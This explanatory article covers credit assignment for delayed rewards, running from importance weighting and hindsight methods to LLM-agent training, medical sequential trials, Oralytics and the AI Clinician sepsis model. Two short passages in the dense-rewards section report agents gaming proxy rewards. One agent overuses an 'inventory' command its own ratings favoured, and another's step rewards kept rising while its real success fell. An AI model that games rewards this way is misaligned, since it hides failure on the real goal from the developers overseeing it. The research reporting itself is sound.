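$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

The estimate is still unbiased, but the product grows or shrinks exponentially with T, which researchers call the *curse of horizon*. The sales agent's log contains random choices between two drafts. If the target policy always sends one particular draft each week, a record matches it with probability ½ each week, and on average only one record in 1,048,576 matches for all 20 weeks. That record has a weight of 1,048,576, and all the others have a weight of zero. A log of a million customers would have a 39% chance of containing no matching record.

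Smaller changes to the policy cause the same problem after more steps. If the target policy chooses one draft 60% of the time instead of 50%, each step divides the effective sample size by 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. A log of 10,000 customers then has an effective sample size of about 4,600 after 20 steps, about 200 after 100 steps, and far less than one after 500 steps.

Step-wise weights help if rewards arrive along the way. Later choices can't affect a reward that has already arrived, so each reward needs only the weights up to its own step:

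$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{k\le t}w_{ik}\Bigr)r_{it}$$

Here w_ik is the weight of customer i's action at step k. With this method, an order in week three has a weight of 8 for one customer in eight, which is manageable. But a contract signed after week twenty still has a weight of 1,048,576, so the method doesn't help with a single late outcome.

Another family of methods reweights situations instead of whole sequences. Each situation's weight is how often the target policy would reach it, by any route, divided by how often the logging policy did. Suppose that each week a customer is either interested or not, and the agent sends message A or B at random. After A, 90% of interested customers stay interested and 30% of the others become interested. After B, the figures are 70% and 10%. At the end, 40% of interested customers sign, compared with 4% of the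 others.

1. From the log, the analyst estimates these percentages. With 10,000 customers and 20 weeks, there are about 100,000 examples of each message.
2. Starting from the first week, the analyst calculates the share of customers who would be interested each week if the agent always sent A. If half are interested at first, the share rises to 75%. In the log it stays at 50%.
3. Each interested customer at the end of the log gets a weight of 75/50 = 1.5, and each of the others gets 25/50 = 0.5.

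The estimated signing rate for always sending A is 31%, compared with 22% in the log. Every record contributes, and no weight is above 1.5.

The method assumes that the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects the future, which is known as the *Markov property*. Tran and colleagues needed the same assumption to predict the long-term effect of continuing actions. The assumption fails if customers get tired of message A after five in a row. Such runs are rare in a random log, so the estimate would stay close to 31% however badly always sending A did. The analyst could add the full message history to each customer's situation, but there are 1,048,576 possible histories, and the curse would return. Adding only the number of recent A messages might be enough, but the analyst would have to think of adding it.

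### Redistributing the reward

Value functions and weights both work forwards from an action to its results. Several newer methods instead start from the result and estimate which actions account for it.

RUDDER trains a neural network with a memory to predict the final result from the sequence so far, using only completed sequences. It then rewards the agent at each step with the change in that prediction. Suppose the prediction for a customer starts at 0.25, rises to 0.30 after the message with the price, jumps to 0.70 when the customer asks for a contract, and reaches 1 when they sign. The rewards for these steps are 0.25, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.30, which add up to the original reward of 1, and every other step gets 0. A final reward corrects any remaining prediction error to keep the total the same, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues can prove that the best policy is the same under the new rewards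 as under the original one.

The reward assigned to each step resembles the temporal-difference error δ. But the network learns from whole sequences, so information doesn't have to travel back one step at a time, and the network's memory can retain the fact that the customer saw the price. If the last record reveals the result, the network can learn to predict from that record and ignore the action that caused the result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid this by giving the network only the changes between one step and the next.

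The researchers tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks with delayed rewards. In one, an agent on a grid must defuse a bomb and then run away, although running away immediately gives more reward in the short term. RUDDER learned all three tasks faster than the standard methods, and its advantage seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. The results were much weaker on 52 Atari video games, where RUDDER learned faster than the baseline on 32 games and had a higher final score on 29. If neither method were better, RUDDER would still score higher on 29 or more games about a quarter of the time. The gains were larger on four games that the researchers chose for their long delays. They also warn that the network handles very long sequences poorly and can produce spurious rewards.

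Later methods often use simpler rules. Some fit a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the final result. Others spread the result evenly over all the steps, as *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes.

### Asking how likely the action was, given the result

Hindsight credit assignment, the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues, compares two probabilities. One is the policy's ordinary probability of taking action a in situation x. The other, written h, is the probability that the agent had taken a, given the situation X_k that it reached k steps later. Their main formula gives the value of an action as

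$$Q(x,a)=r(x,a)+E\left[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid x,X_k)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\,R_k\right]$$

where r(x, a) is the immediate reward, R_k is the reward k steps later, and the average runs over everything the policy does, not only the cases where it took action a. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability of reaching X_k after action a divided by the probability of reaching it at all. It is above 1 if the action made the result more likely, below 1 if it made it less likely, and exactly 1 if it made no difference.

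In the sales example, 60% of the customers who signed had seen the price, and the policy mentions it 50% of the time, so the ratio is 1.2. The value of mentioning the price is 25% × 1.2 = 30%, which is correct. Leaving it out has a ratio of 0.8 and a value of 20%. Each contract therefore improves the estimate for both drafts, including the one the customer didn't get. For the other nineteen messages, the ratio is 1 and the value is 25%, the same as the average, so they get no credit and add no noise.

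Nobody knows h, so a model has to learn it by predicting past actions from the results that followed them. To find out that 60% of signers saw the price, the company needs about as many contracts as it would to compare the two drafts directly. The formula saves data only if something makes h easier to learn than the value. For example, the model might be able to apply what it learns from one situation to many others, or the agent might pass through informative situations along the way.

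Experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues show both possibilities. They compared their method with ordinary policy gradients on three tiny tasks, averaging 100 runs of each. In one task, the first choice decided the final reward, and everything in between was noise. The version that used the final situation handled the noise best. The version that used only the total reward did no better than the ordinary method, because it first had to learn the distribution of the noise. In another task, the researchers hid the informative situation from the agent, and the ranking reversed. They left larger problems to later work. Two follow-up papers, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023), are largely about why h is hard to estimate in practice.

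### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate a different source of noise with a football match. Alice plays badly, but her teammate Megan, whom she has never met, is excellent, and they win. An ordinary learner reinforces everything Alice did. A baseline set before the match doesn't help, because Alice had no reason then to expect more than a 50% chance of winning. Afterwards she knows how good Megan is, and a baseline that uses this knowledge would put the chance of winning close to 1. The win then barely exceeds the baseline, so Alice correctly learns almost nothing from it.

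Counterfactual credit assignment replaces the baseline V(x_t) with V(x_t, Φ_t), where Φ_t is information that arrives after the action. If Φ_t is independent of the action, given the situation, the update stays unbiased and the difference between the result and the baseline varies no more than before. In the sales example, suppose the agent learns at the end that half the customers had frozen budgets and could never have signed. Among the rest, 60% sign with the price and 40% without it. The baseline becomes 0 for the frozen customers and 0.5 for the others, and the variance falls from 0.19 to 0.125. The agent needs two thirds as many customers to learn the same thing.

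Without this condition, Φ could include whether the customer asked for a contract. If the price had prompted them to ask, the baseline would absorb the price's effect and the message would lose its credit. If Φ included the signature, the baseline would always equal the result, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train the model that extracts Φ to leave out anything that reveals the agent's actions. They report better learning than with standard methods in environments they built with outside noise, long delays and several overlapping tasks.

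*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) argues that none of these methods fully separates skill from luck. In its test, the agent takes one of two branches and gets a reward of 1 or 0. On one branch the agent's last action decides the reward, and on the other a coin toss decides it, whatever the agent does. If the agent acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so ordinary methods don't favor the branch where skill matters. The paper's alternative takes a finished sequence, redraws some of its actions, replays it with the same luck wherever the situation and action are unchanged, and measures the difference in the result. Each action's credit is its average contribution over many combinations of redrawn actions, a rule known in game theory as the *Shapley value*.

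In three small environments, the method learned where earlier methods were slow or failed. But the replay has to sample new events whenever the altered sequence differs from the real one. This is easy in a small simulated world, but for a real customer it would require a model of what that customer would have done.

### Language-model agents

Researchers working on language-model agents have returned to these ideas because these agents often get a single reward at the end of a long task. A standard training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then credits every action in the attempt with that score.

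HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adds a separate credit for each step. After an attempt, the researchers put the successful result into the model's prompt and have the model calculate how probable each of its own actions now looks. This gives a score s_t for each step, which they divide by the average score of all T steps in the attempt:

$$\rho_t=\frac{s_t}{\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}s_k}$$

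The method limits ρ_t to a fixed range, multiplies it by the final reward, normalizes the result across the group and adds it to the GRPO credit. Scoring actions that the model has already written takes only about 8% of the training time.

In the original theory, the denominator is the same action's probability without knowledge of the result, but HCAPO uses the average score of all the actions in the attempt. Suppose that average is 0.6. An obvious action, with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model knows the result, should have a ratio of 1 but gets 1.5. A clever action, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 once the model knows the result, should have a ratio of 5 but gets 0.83. HCAPO may therefore reward predictable actions more than decisive ones. The paper's reason for using the average is that the ordinary probability is intractable when an action can be any text, but a model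 can calculate the probability of a text it has already written.

The researchers tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO succeeded 91.4% of the time on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. They took the GRPO figures from earlier papers. GiGPO, a rival method that compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts, had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs.

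### Dense rewards, with the outcome as the goal

A reward at every step would make learning faster, but the step rewards may not match the real goal. For example, in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model rate each of its actions +1 or −1 after each attempt at a text game. It gave +1 to 81% of its uses of the "inventory" command, which only lists what the player is carrying. After the agent was trained on these ratings, the command made up 24% of all its actions.

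The remedy adds a reward that depends on how closely the model's ratings of an attempt match its real score. The agent gets the full reward if the two differ by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the full penalty if they differ by 0.6 or more. Across three text environments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on the environment's rewards succeeded in 22.3% of unseen tasks. Adding uncorrected ratings raised that to 27.4%, and adding corrected ones raised it to 30.5%.

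Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, separate the two roles more strictly. They use step rewards to find new behaviour but never to judge it:

1. They train a model to assign a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the attempt's final result.
2. They briefly train a copy of the agent on these step rewards and let it attempt tasks.
3. They delete the step rewards from the copy's attempts and replace them with the real final results.
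4. They train the main agent on final results only, using its own attempts for seven eighths of the data and the copy's most successful attempts for the rest.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised GRPO's success rate from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld and from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop. When the researchers trained an agent on the step rewards alone, its success rate on WebShop rose at first and then fell, while its step rewards kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, a smaller-scale version of the surrogate problem from the previous section, and developers would miss it if they tracked only the step rewards.

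Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) use no step rewards in *Depth Before Breadth*. They return the agent to a point partway through a task and let it continue several times. If it succeeds in three of four continuations from one point and one of four from another, the actions that led to the better point get credit for the difference. They judge each continuation only against others from the same point. They start near the end of a known successful attempt and move the starting point back as the agent improves.

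The table shows success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model. Where two papers report different results for the same method, it gives both.

| Method | How it assigns credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same credit for the whole attempt | 77.6%, 78.4% | 66.1%, 68.5% |
| GiGPO | Compares actions from the same situation | 90.8%, 92.4% | 72.8%, 75.3% |
| HCAPO | Model scores its own actions in hindsight | 91.4% | 73.8% |
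| RSPO with GiGPO | As GiGPO, with extra exploration | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | Several continuations from one point | 96.1% | 82.6% |

Crediting individual steps clearly beats crediting the whole attempt. The order among the step-level methods is less certain, because the gap between GiGPO's two results is larger than the gap between GiGPO and HCAPO. Du and colleagues also evaluated only one trained model, so their result doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

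### Customers cannot be restarted

All these methods were developed in environments that can be restarted at any time. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the standard GRPO agent made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks before every update, for 150 updates. It therefore made 19,200 attempts, each with an immediate result. A sales agent has only one attempt per customer and learns the result twenty weeks later.

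Without restarts, GRPO would have to compare results from different customers. This comparison is still unbiased if the agent chooses at random, but it is much noisier. GiGPO needs several attempts to pass through the same situation, which real conversations almost never do. In medicine, the method of Du and colleagues would require returning a patient to the third day of an illness to try four ways of continuing treatment.

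Success in these tests also depends little on luck, because ALFWorld and WebShop check whether the agent did what the task asked. By contrast, if only 2% of customers buy, and most of those would have bought anyway, a method that prefers to learn from successful attempts would learn mostly from sales the agent didn't cause. HCAPO also relies on the language model's general knowledge to recognise which actions led to success. That knowledge includes the fact that an agent must open a fridge before taking something out, but not why a particular customer signed. The tasks are short too, with GRPO's attempts at WebShop averaging about eight steps.

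An agent with live customers can still learn from individual steps if it randomizes them and records the probabilities. In the sales example, each of the twenty choices is a separate experiment on the same customers. By the sample-size rule, about 600 customers are enough to detect the ten-point effect of the price, or an equally large effect at any other step, with 80% power. With twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the company should expect about one false alarm. Each comparison also averages over the random choices at the other steps, so it could miss a draft that works only after a particular earlier message.

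## How does medicine learn rules for a sequence of treatments?

Doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment, and they often make several decisions before they learn the outcome. Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have worked on how to learn from such sequences of decisions when each patient provides only one.

A *dynamic treatment regime* is a rule that chooses each treatment based on the patient's history so far. For example, a regime might start with drug A, continue it if the patient responds, and add drug B if not. This differs from a fixed schedule, such as six weeks of A and then six weeks of B, which ignores how the patient is doing. In reinforcement-learning terms, a regime is a policy for a sequence of decisions. *Unveiling Bias in Sequential Decision Making* (2023) traces the methods for comparing regimes to work by the epidemiologist James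 Robins in 1986 and the statistician Susan Murphy in 2003, among others.

### When a lab value is both a result and a reason

Suppose doctors are caring for 2,000 patients with a chronic infection. They give a drug to a random half and nothing to the rest. After six months, blood tests show a low result, which is a bad sign, in 30% of the treated patients and 60% of the others. For the second half of the year, the doctors give the drug to 80% of the patients with a low result and 20% of those with a normal one.

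The blood test is a confounder for the second decision, because doctors use it to choose the treatment and it predicts how the patient will fare. But the first decision also affects it. The table shows the patients who got the drug both times and those who never got it.

| Drug | Blood test | Patients | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both times | Low | 240 | 120 (50%) |
| Both times | Normal | 140 | 126 (90%) |
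| Never | Low | 120 | 48 (40%) |
| Never | Normal | 320 | 256 (80%) |

Without adjusting for the blood test, the drug looks harmful. Of the patients who always took it, 65% stayed well (246 of 380), compared with 69% of those who never did (304 of 440). The always-treated group includes many patients with low results, because doctors continued the drug in response to those results.

If we adjust for the blood test by comparing patients with the same result, the drug adds ten percentage points in each group. This estimate is also wrong because it leaves out the benefit of the early treatment halving the share of patients with a low result. The true gain is 22 points.

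*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives a second reason why adjusting fails. Suppose frail patients tend to have low results and also do badly later. A patient whose result is low despite the drug is then probably frailer than one whose result is low without it, so comparing the two makes the early treatment look worse than it is.

### The g-formula and weighting

Robins's *g-formula* avoids both errors by letting the blood test change as it would under each treatment:

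$$V(a_1,a_2)=\sum_{x_1}p(x_1)\sum_{x_2}p(x_2\mid x_1,a_1)\,\mu(x_1,a_1,x_2,a_2)$$

Here x₁ is what the doctors know at the first decision, x₂ is what they learn before the second, and μ is the average outcome for patients with that history. The important term is p(x₂ | x₁, a₁), the distribution of blood results after treatment a₁. In the example, nothing distinguishes the patients at the start, so x₁ drops out. The share of patients who stay well is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90% = 78% if they always get the drug and 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56% if they never get it.

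To evaluate a regime, the analyst replaces a₂ with the treatment the rule prescribes for each history. Under the rule "give the drug at first and continue only if the blood test is low", 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% = 71% of patients stay well.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answers if the analyst multiplies each patient's weights for the two decisions. A patient with a low result who took the drug both times counts as 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 patients, and one with a normal result counts as 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10. The weighted number of patients who stay well is 120 × 2.5 + 126 × 10 = 1,560 out of 2,000, or 78%. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* shows that the two formulas are equivalent in general.

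Both methods depend on three assumptions:

- There must be no hidden confounder at any decision. Frailty does no harm if it affects only the blood test and the patient's health, but it does if the doctors also noticed it and acted on it.
- There must be overlap at every decision, for every history that the regime leads to.
- The treatment in the record must be the one the patient really took.

Real patients have dozens of lab values, so analysts also have to use models instead of a small table. The g-formula needs a model of how each value responds to treatment, and weighting needs a model of how the doctors chose. The first assumption is doubtful for most hospital files, including the sepsis records that reinforcement-learning researchers have studied. Many medical researchers don't adjust for changing confounders. In the systematic review *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided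 Trials Using Observational Data*, only 28 studies (60%) reported any method for doing so. Weighting was the most common, at 40%, and 9% used the g-formula.

### Randomizing at every decision

A *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, or SMART, removes the first two worries. Researchers assign the first treatment at random, then randomize some or all patients again at later decision points. According to *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2024), the design dates back to papers by Lavori and Dawson in 2004 and Murphy in 2005.

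Suppose patients start on drug A or drug B. Those who respond stay on their drug, and 60% of them recover. For those who don't, doctors can add the other drug or switch to it.

| First drug | Patients who respond | Recovery after failure, if the doctors add | Recovery after failure, if they switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 50% |

Drug A looks better at first because more patients respond to it. To find the best plan, the analyst works backwards:

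1. After A fails, adding is better than switching (30% against 20%). After B fails, switching is better (50% against 20%).
2. With those choices fixed, starting with A leads to recovery in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45% of patients. Starting with B leads to recovery in 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 50% = 54%.

The value of "the first drug has failed" is the value of the best second step, which is what a value function computes in reinforcement learning. Two separate trials would have led the doctors to the worse 45% plan. They would have picked A in the first trial for its higher response rate, and adding in the second, run on patients for whom A had failed.

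In a trial with 400 patients, 200 start on each drug. On drug A, 100 respond and 100 don't, and the researchers assign 50 of the non-responders to adding a drug and 50 to switching drugs. On drug B, 80 respond and 120 don't, so 60 go to each option.

| Plan | Recovery rate | Patients who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| A, then add | 45% | 150 |
| A, then switch | 40% | 150 |
| B, then add | 36% | 140 |
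| B, then switch | 54% | 140 |

The last column adds up to 580 because each responder follows two plans. To estimate a plan's recovery rate, the analyst counts each responder twice, because they had a 50% chance of getting that first drug. Each non-responder counts four times, because they had a 25% chance of getting that exact sequence.

The largest group has 150 patients, so the results are imprecise. The nine-point gap between the best plan with B and the best plan with A has a standard error of about 6.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +21. By the sample-size rule, the trial would need about 1,450 patients to detect the gap reliably. A simpler trial of only those two plans would need about 960, but the researchers would have to know beforehand which two to test. If the true gap is nine points, the better plan would still come out ahead about 93% of the time in the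 current trial, which may be enough for someone who has to choose one. The evidence about the second step alone is weaker, because comparing adding with switching after A fails takes about 300 patients per group and the trial has 50.

Adding treatment options leaves fewer patients on each plan. *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* describes a cancer-pain trial in which researchers also randomized the patients who responded, producing eight plans. With 400 patients and a 50% response rate, only 100 would follow each plan.

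### Two sequential trials

The most influential study of a real sequence of treatments is STAR*D, an American depression trial that ran from 2001 to 2007 and enrolled 4,041 outpatients. Everyone started on the antidepressant citalopram. Patients who were still depressed after about 14 weeks moved to a second level, where they could switch to another treatment or add one, and then to a third and a fourth if necessary. As *Examining the Impact of Patient-Reported Hope for Improvement and Patient Satisfaction* explains, patients could say which strategies they would accept, and the researchers randomized them only among those strategies. This kept the trial close to ordinary care, but treatments can be compared fairly only among patients who accepted the same options. STAR*D also can't show which drug to start with, because everyone started with the same one.

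*Systematic review of structured care pathways in major depressive disorder* reports the study's remission rates, meaning the share of patients with almost no remaining symptoms, as 37% after the first level, 56% after the second, 62% after the third and 67% after the fourth. The 67% is theoretical because it assumes that everyone who had not recovered went on to the next level, when many had left the study. If a quarter of the remaining patients left before each later level and none of them recovered, the same success rates would give 57%.

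Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring STAR*D*, say that the main STAR*D publications departed from the trial's own analysis plan. They cite earlier reanalyses that found lower cumulative remission and put sustained remission after 12 months at only 3.1% to 8.4%. One of those reanalyses, by Edmund Pigott and colleagues (2023), estimated cumulative remission at 35%. The original investigators, led by John Rush, rejected it that year in a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, arguing that Pigott's team had wrongly excluded many patients, including some who had recovered.

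Part of this dispute is about which recovery rate to report. The 67% is an estimate of how many people might recover if everybody continued treatment, and it is too optimistic as an estimate of how many enrolled people did recover. The second rate usually matters more for a policy that people are free to abandon. Developers of a sales agent would face the same choice with customers who stop replying. STAR*D also had no placebo group, so we can't tell from any of these figures how many recoveries the drugs caused.

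STAR-OM, a more recent SMART, ran in 15 methadone clinics in Vietnam and enrolled people in treatment for opioid addiction who also used methamphetamine. *Interventions for methamphetamine use among people on methadone maintenance treatment in Vietnam* describes the first stage. Half the participants got 12 weeks of contingency management, which rewards people for staying off the drug, and the other half got six weeks of it followed by six weeks of group education. In week 13 the researchers assessed who had responded, and a second stage followed. They enrolled the first participant in June 2021 and finished collecting data in May 2024, so the two-stage trial took almost three years.

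### Hundreds of small randomizations per person

In a *micro-randomized trial*, an app decides at random, often several times a day, whether to send a small prompt. Researchers then compare what people did shortly afterwards:

$$\beta_t=E[Y_t\mid A_t=1]-E[Y_t\mid A_t=0]$$

A_t is 1 if the app sent a prompt at decision t, and Y_t is an outcome such as steps in the next half hour. Because the outcome follows almost at once, each comparison needs the weight for only one decision, however long the trial lasts. But β_t measures only the immediate response, averaged over the prompts the person happened to get earlier. It doesn't measure how a year of prompts would affect someone's health, or whether the immediate effect would persist if the app sent twice as many.

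The 42-day HeartSteps trial enrolled 44 inactive adults. Its app could suggest a short walk up to five times a day, or about 210 times per person, but sent nothing if someone was already walking. Averaged over the whole trial, a walking suggestion added 59 steps in the next 30 minutes, a 24% increase. At the start, it added 271 steps, or 107%. If the effect declined steadily, it had disappeared by about the end of the fourth week. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect on steps.

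The VALENTINE trial followed people for longer. Four times a day for six months, Resnicow, Murphy and colleagues randomly decided whether to send a message to the smartwatches of patients starting cardiac rehabilitation, making about 730 decisions per person. In the first 30 days, a message raised steps in the following hour by 17% among Fitbit users and 10% among Apple Watch users, according to the University of Michigan's *Physical activity improves early with text messages in patients with heart problems*. For Apple Watch users, HCPLive (2024) reports later effects of 1% for days 31 to 120 (95% interval −4% to 5%) and 6% for days 121 to 182 (0% to 11%). The late rise may be real, but the lower end of its interval is about zero.

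The effect also faded in a six-week trial with 93 students, where text messages at first added 729 steps a day. An agent that learned in the first week that such prompts work, and then stopped checking, would keep sending them after they had stopped working. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review, found an immediate effect on steps in four micro-randomized trials and none in three others. It also pooled four ordinary randomized trials of such apps, where the average gain was 534 steps a day with an interval from −79 to 1,147.

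### Oralytics, where the algorithm learned during the trial

HeartSteps and VALENTINE used fixed randomization probabilities. In Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the probabilities as results came in. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Los Angeles that enrolled 79 dental patients between September 2023 and July 2024. Each took part for 70 days, with two decisions a day about whether to send a message. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the developers' earlier data covered only 32 people over 28 days. The researchers had sent those people no messages, so the data had no overlap for that action.

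The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling:

1. Every morning it describes each participant by the time of day of the next decision, their brushing over the past week, how many prompts they had recently received and whether they had opened the app the day before.
2. From a linear model of the reward, it works out how likely a prompt is to help in that situation. It turns this into a probability of sending one, which always stays between 20% and 80%.
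3. It draws at random whether to send the prompt. A toothbrush with sensors measures the brushing that follows, in seconds.
4. Every Sunday, it updates the model with everybody's data.

The reward was the brushing measure minus a penalty for sending prompts when they were likely to become unwelcome. Because there were only 140 decisions per person, the developers used this penalty to approximate a prompt's later effects, so the algorithm didn't have to assign credit over a long sequence. They also used one model for everyone. In simulations built from the trial's data, brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models, a trivial gain.

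To check whether the algorithm had learned anything, the researchers re-ran it 500 times in simulations where prompts had no effect in a given situation. In the real trial, the algorithm had learned to favour prompts in the evening for people who brushed badly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app. The simulations seldom produced such a strong trend, so the learning was probably real. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that prompts help similar people in the morning when they had received more prompts, but the simulations often produced the same pattern by chance. A plot of the algorithm's estimates alone would have suggested that it had learned in both cases.

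The trial's registered main aim was to find out whether prompts improve brushing. Trella and colleagues left that analysis to a separate publication, so their results show that the algorithm could learn but not how much a prompt helped. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, a later paper by Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), suggests that many prompts came too late to help. They found 1,808 half-day periods in which a participant got a prompt and also brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant had already brushed when the prompt arrived, because the app relied on the usual brushing times participants gave at the start. If late prompts do nothing, the measured effect across all 1,808 periods is about half that of a timely prompt, so detecting it takes about four times as many observations.

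In a follow-up trial, a model predicts when each person will next brush and schedules a prompt accordingly, and each prompt has a fixed 50% chance of being sent. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59% of the model's scheduled times fell within three hours before brushing, compared with 49% of the times people had provided themselves. Better timing should make prompts more useful, but these early results don't measure whether anyone brushed longer.

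### Why a learning algorithm complicates the analysis

When an algorithm shifts its probabilities towards whatever has worked, the simple averages in its log become biased. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) demonstrates this with a trial of two messages, in which the one that did better in the first half goes to 90% of the people in the second. Suppose each half has 100 people, and a message that sells to 10% of people makes either three or seven sales among its first 50. After the bad start, it goes to ten more people and makes about one more sale, so its average is 4/60, or 6.7%. After the good start, it goes to 90 more people and makes about nine more sales, so its average is 16/140, or 11.4%. The mean of the two averages is 9%, below the true 10%, because the algorithm collects too little data after a bad start to correct the bad luck.

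Weighting by the recorded probabilities removes the bias. Each early sale then counts as two, and each later sale as 10 after the bad start or 1.11 after the good one. The estimates become 8% and 12%, which average 10%.

*Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022) points out another problem with shared learning. If one participant's results change what the next one receives, their records are no longer independent, and the usual confidence intervals don't apply. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) shows that, even when the only goal is a precise comparison, adapting the probabilities beats a constant 50/50 split only if it reduces variance by more than the error added by setting the probabilities from noisy data.

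### What AI training could borrow, and at what cost

Developers of AI agents could randomize a few important decisions instead of every message. The sales agent in the previous section sent twenty messages with two drafts each, so only one customer in a million would match a given plan throughout. If its developers instead randomized only the opening offer and what to do about customers who hadn't replied after two weeks, with two options for each, there would be four plans. At least a quarter of customers would match each plan, and no weight would exceed four. The developers would learn nothing about the wording of the seventh message, but it probably doesn't matter much.

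They could also set a minimum probability for every action, as Oralytics did. With a minimum of 20%, the weight for a single decision never exceeds five, and the agent keeps collecting evidence on whether an action still works. But the agent also takes the less promising action at least 20% of the time, which is acceptable for toothbrushing reminders. For riskier decisions, the developers would have to limit the choice to options that experts consider reasonable, as medical trials do, and would learn nothing about the others.

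Trials like this also need a plan for technical failures. The Oralytics service went down more than once, affecting up to 24 participants at a time. Each participant's phone held a schedule for the full 70 days, which the app followed until the service came back. When the algorithm couldn't read its database, it sent prompts with a known probability of 50%, so the records from those days were still usable.

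The number of recoveries lost by running a trial depends on how good current practice is. In the 400-patient example, the four plans have an average recovery rate of 43.75%, so about 175 patients recover. If doctors normally start with A and then add B, 180 would have recovered without the trial, five more than with it. If the trial then leads doctors to switch to the 54% plan, the extra recoveries among the next 56 patients make up for those five. If doctors were already using the 54% plan, 216 would have recovered without the trial, so 41 fewer patients recover in a trial that confirms what doctors were doing.

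## What happened when reinforcement learning was applied to sepsis records?

Trials like Oralytics collect new data, but hospitals already have records of a very large number of treatment decisions and their outcomes. The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from such records concerns *sepsis*, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. To keep blood flowing to the organs, doctors give these patients intravenous fluid and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much fluid can damage the organs. Nobody knows how much of each treatment an individual patient needs, and practice varies widely.

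### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described a system that recommends both doses. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups, and each group served as one situation, or *state*.
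2. They sorted the doses of each treatment into five levels, one of which was no treatment. This gave 25 possible actions per block.
3. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
4. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per block.
5. From the counts, they calculated which action had the highest expected reward in each state.

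They built 500 such models, each from a different random 80% of the data. They evaluated each policy on the remaining 20% with self-normalized weights, which medical papers call *weighted importance sampling*, and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. Then they tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because those records did not cover 90 days.

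On a scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 and the learned policy 84.5. The policy recommended less fluid on average, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

### An estimate in which almost everyone survives

The learned policy's estimated value of 84.5 is about what the method would give if every patient survived. A patient who survives earns +100, discounted by 0.99 for each block after the first, which comes to 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3 for a full 72-hour record of 18 blocks. In reality, 16.4% of the patients died. Shorter records lose less to discounting, so the estimate is consistent with some deaths. But even with no discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of 7.8%, less than half the real one.

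Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. An estimated drop of more than half in the death rate is therefore much more likely to reflect a flaw in the method than a discovery.

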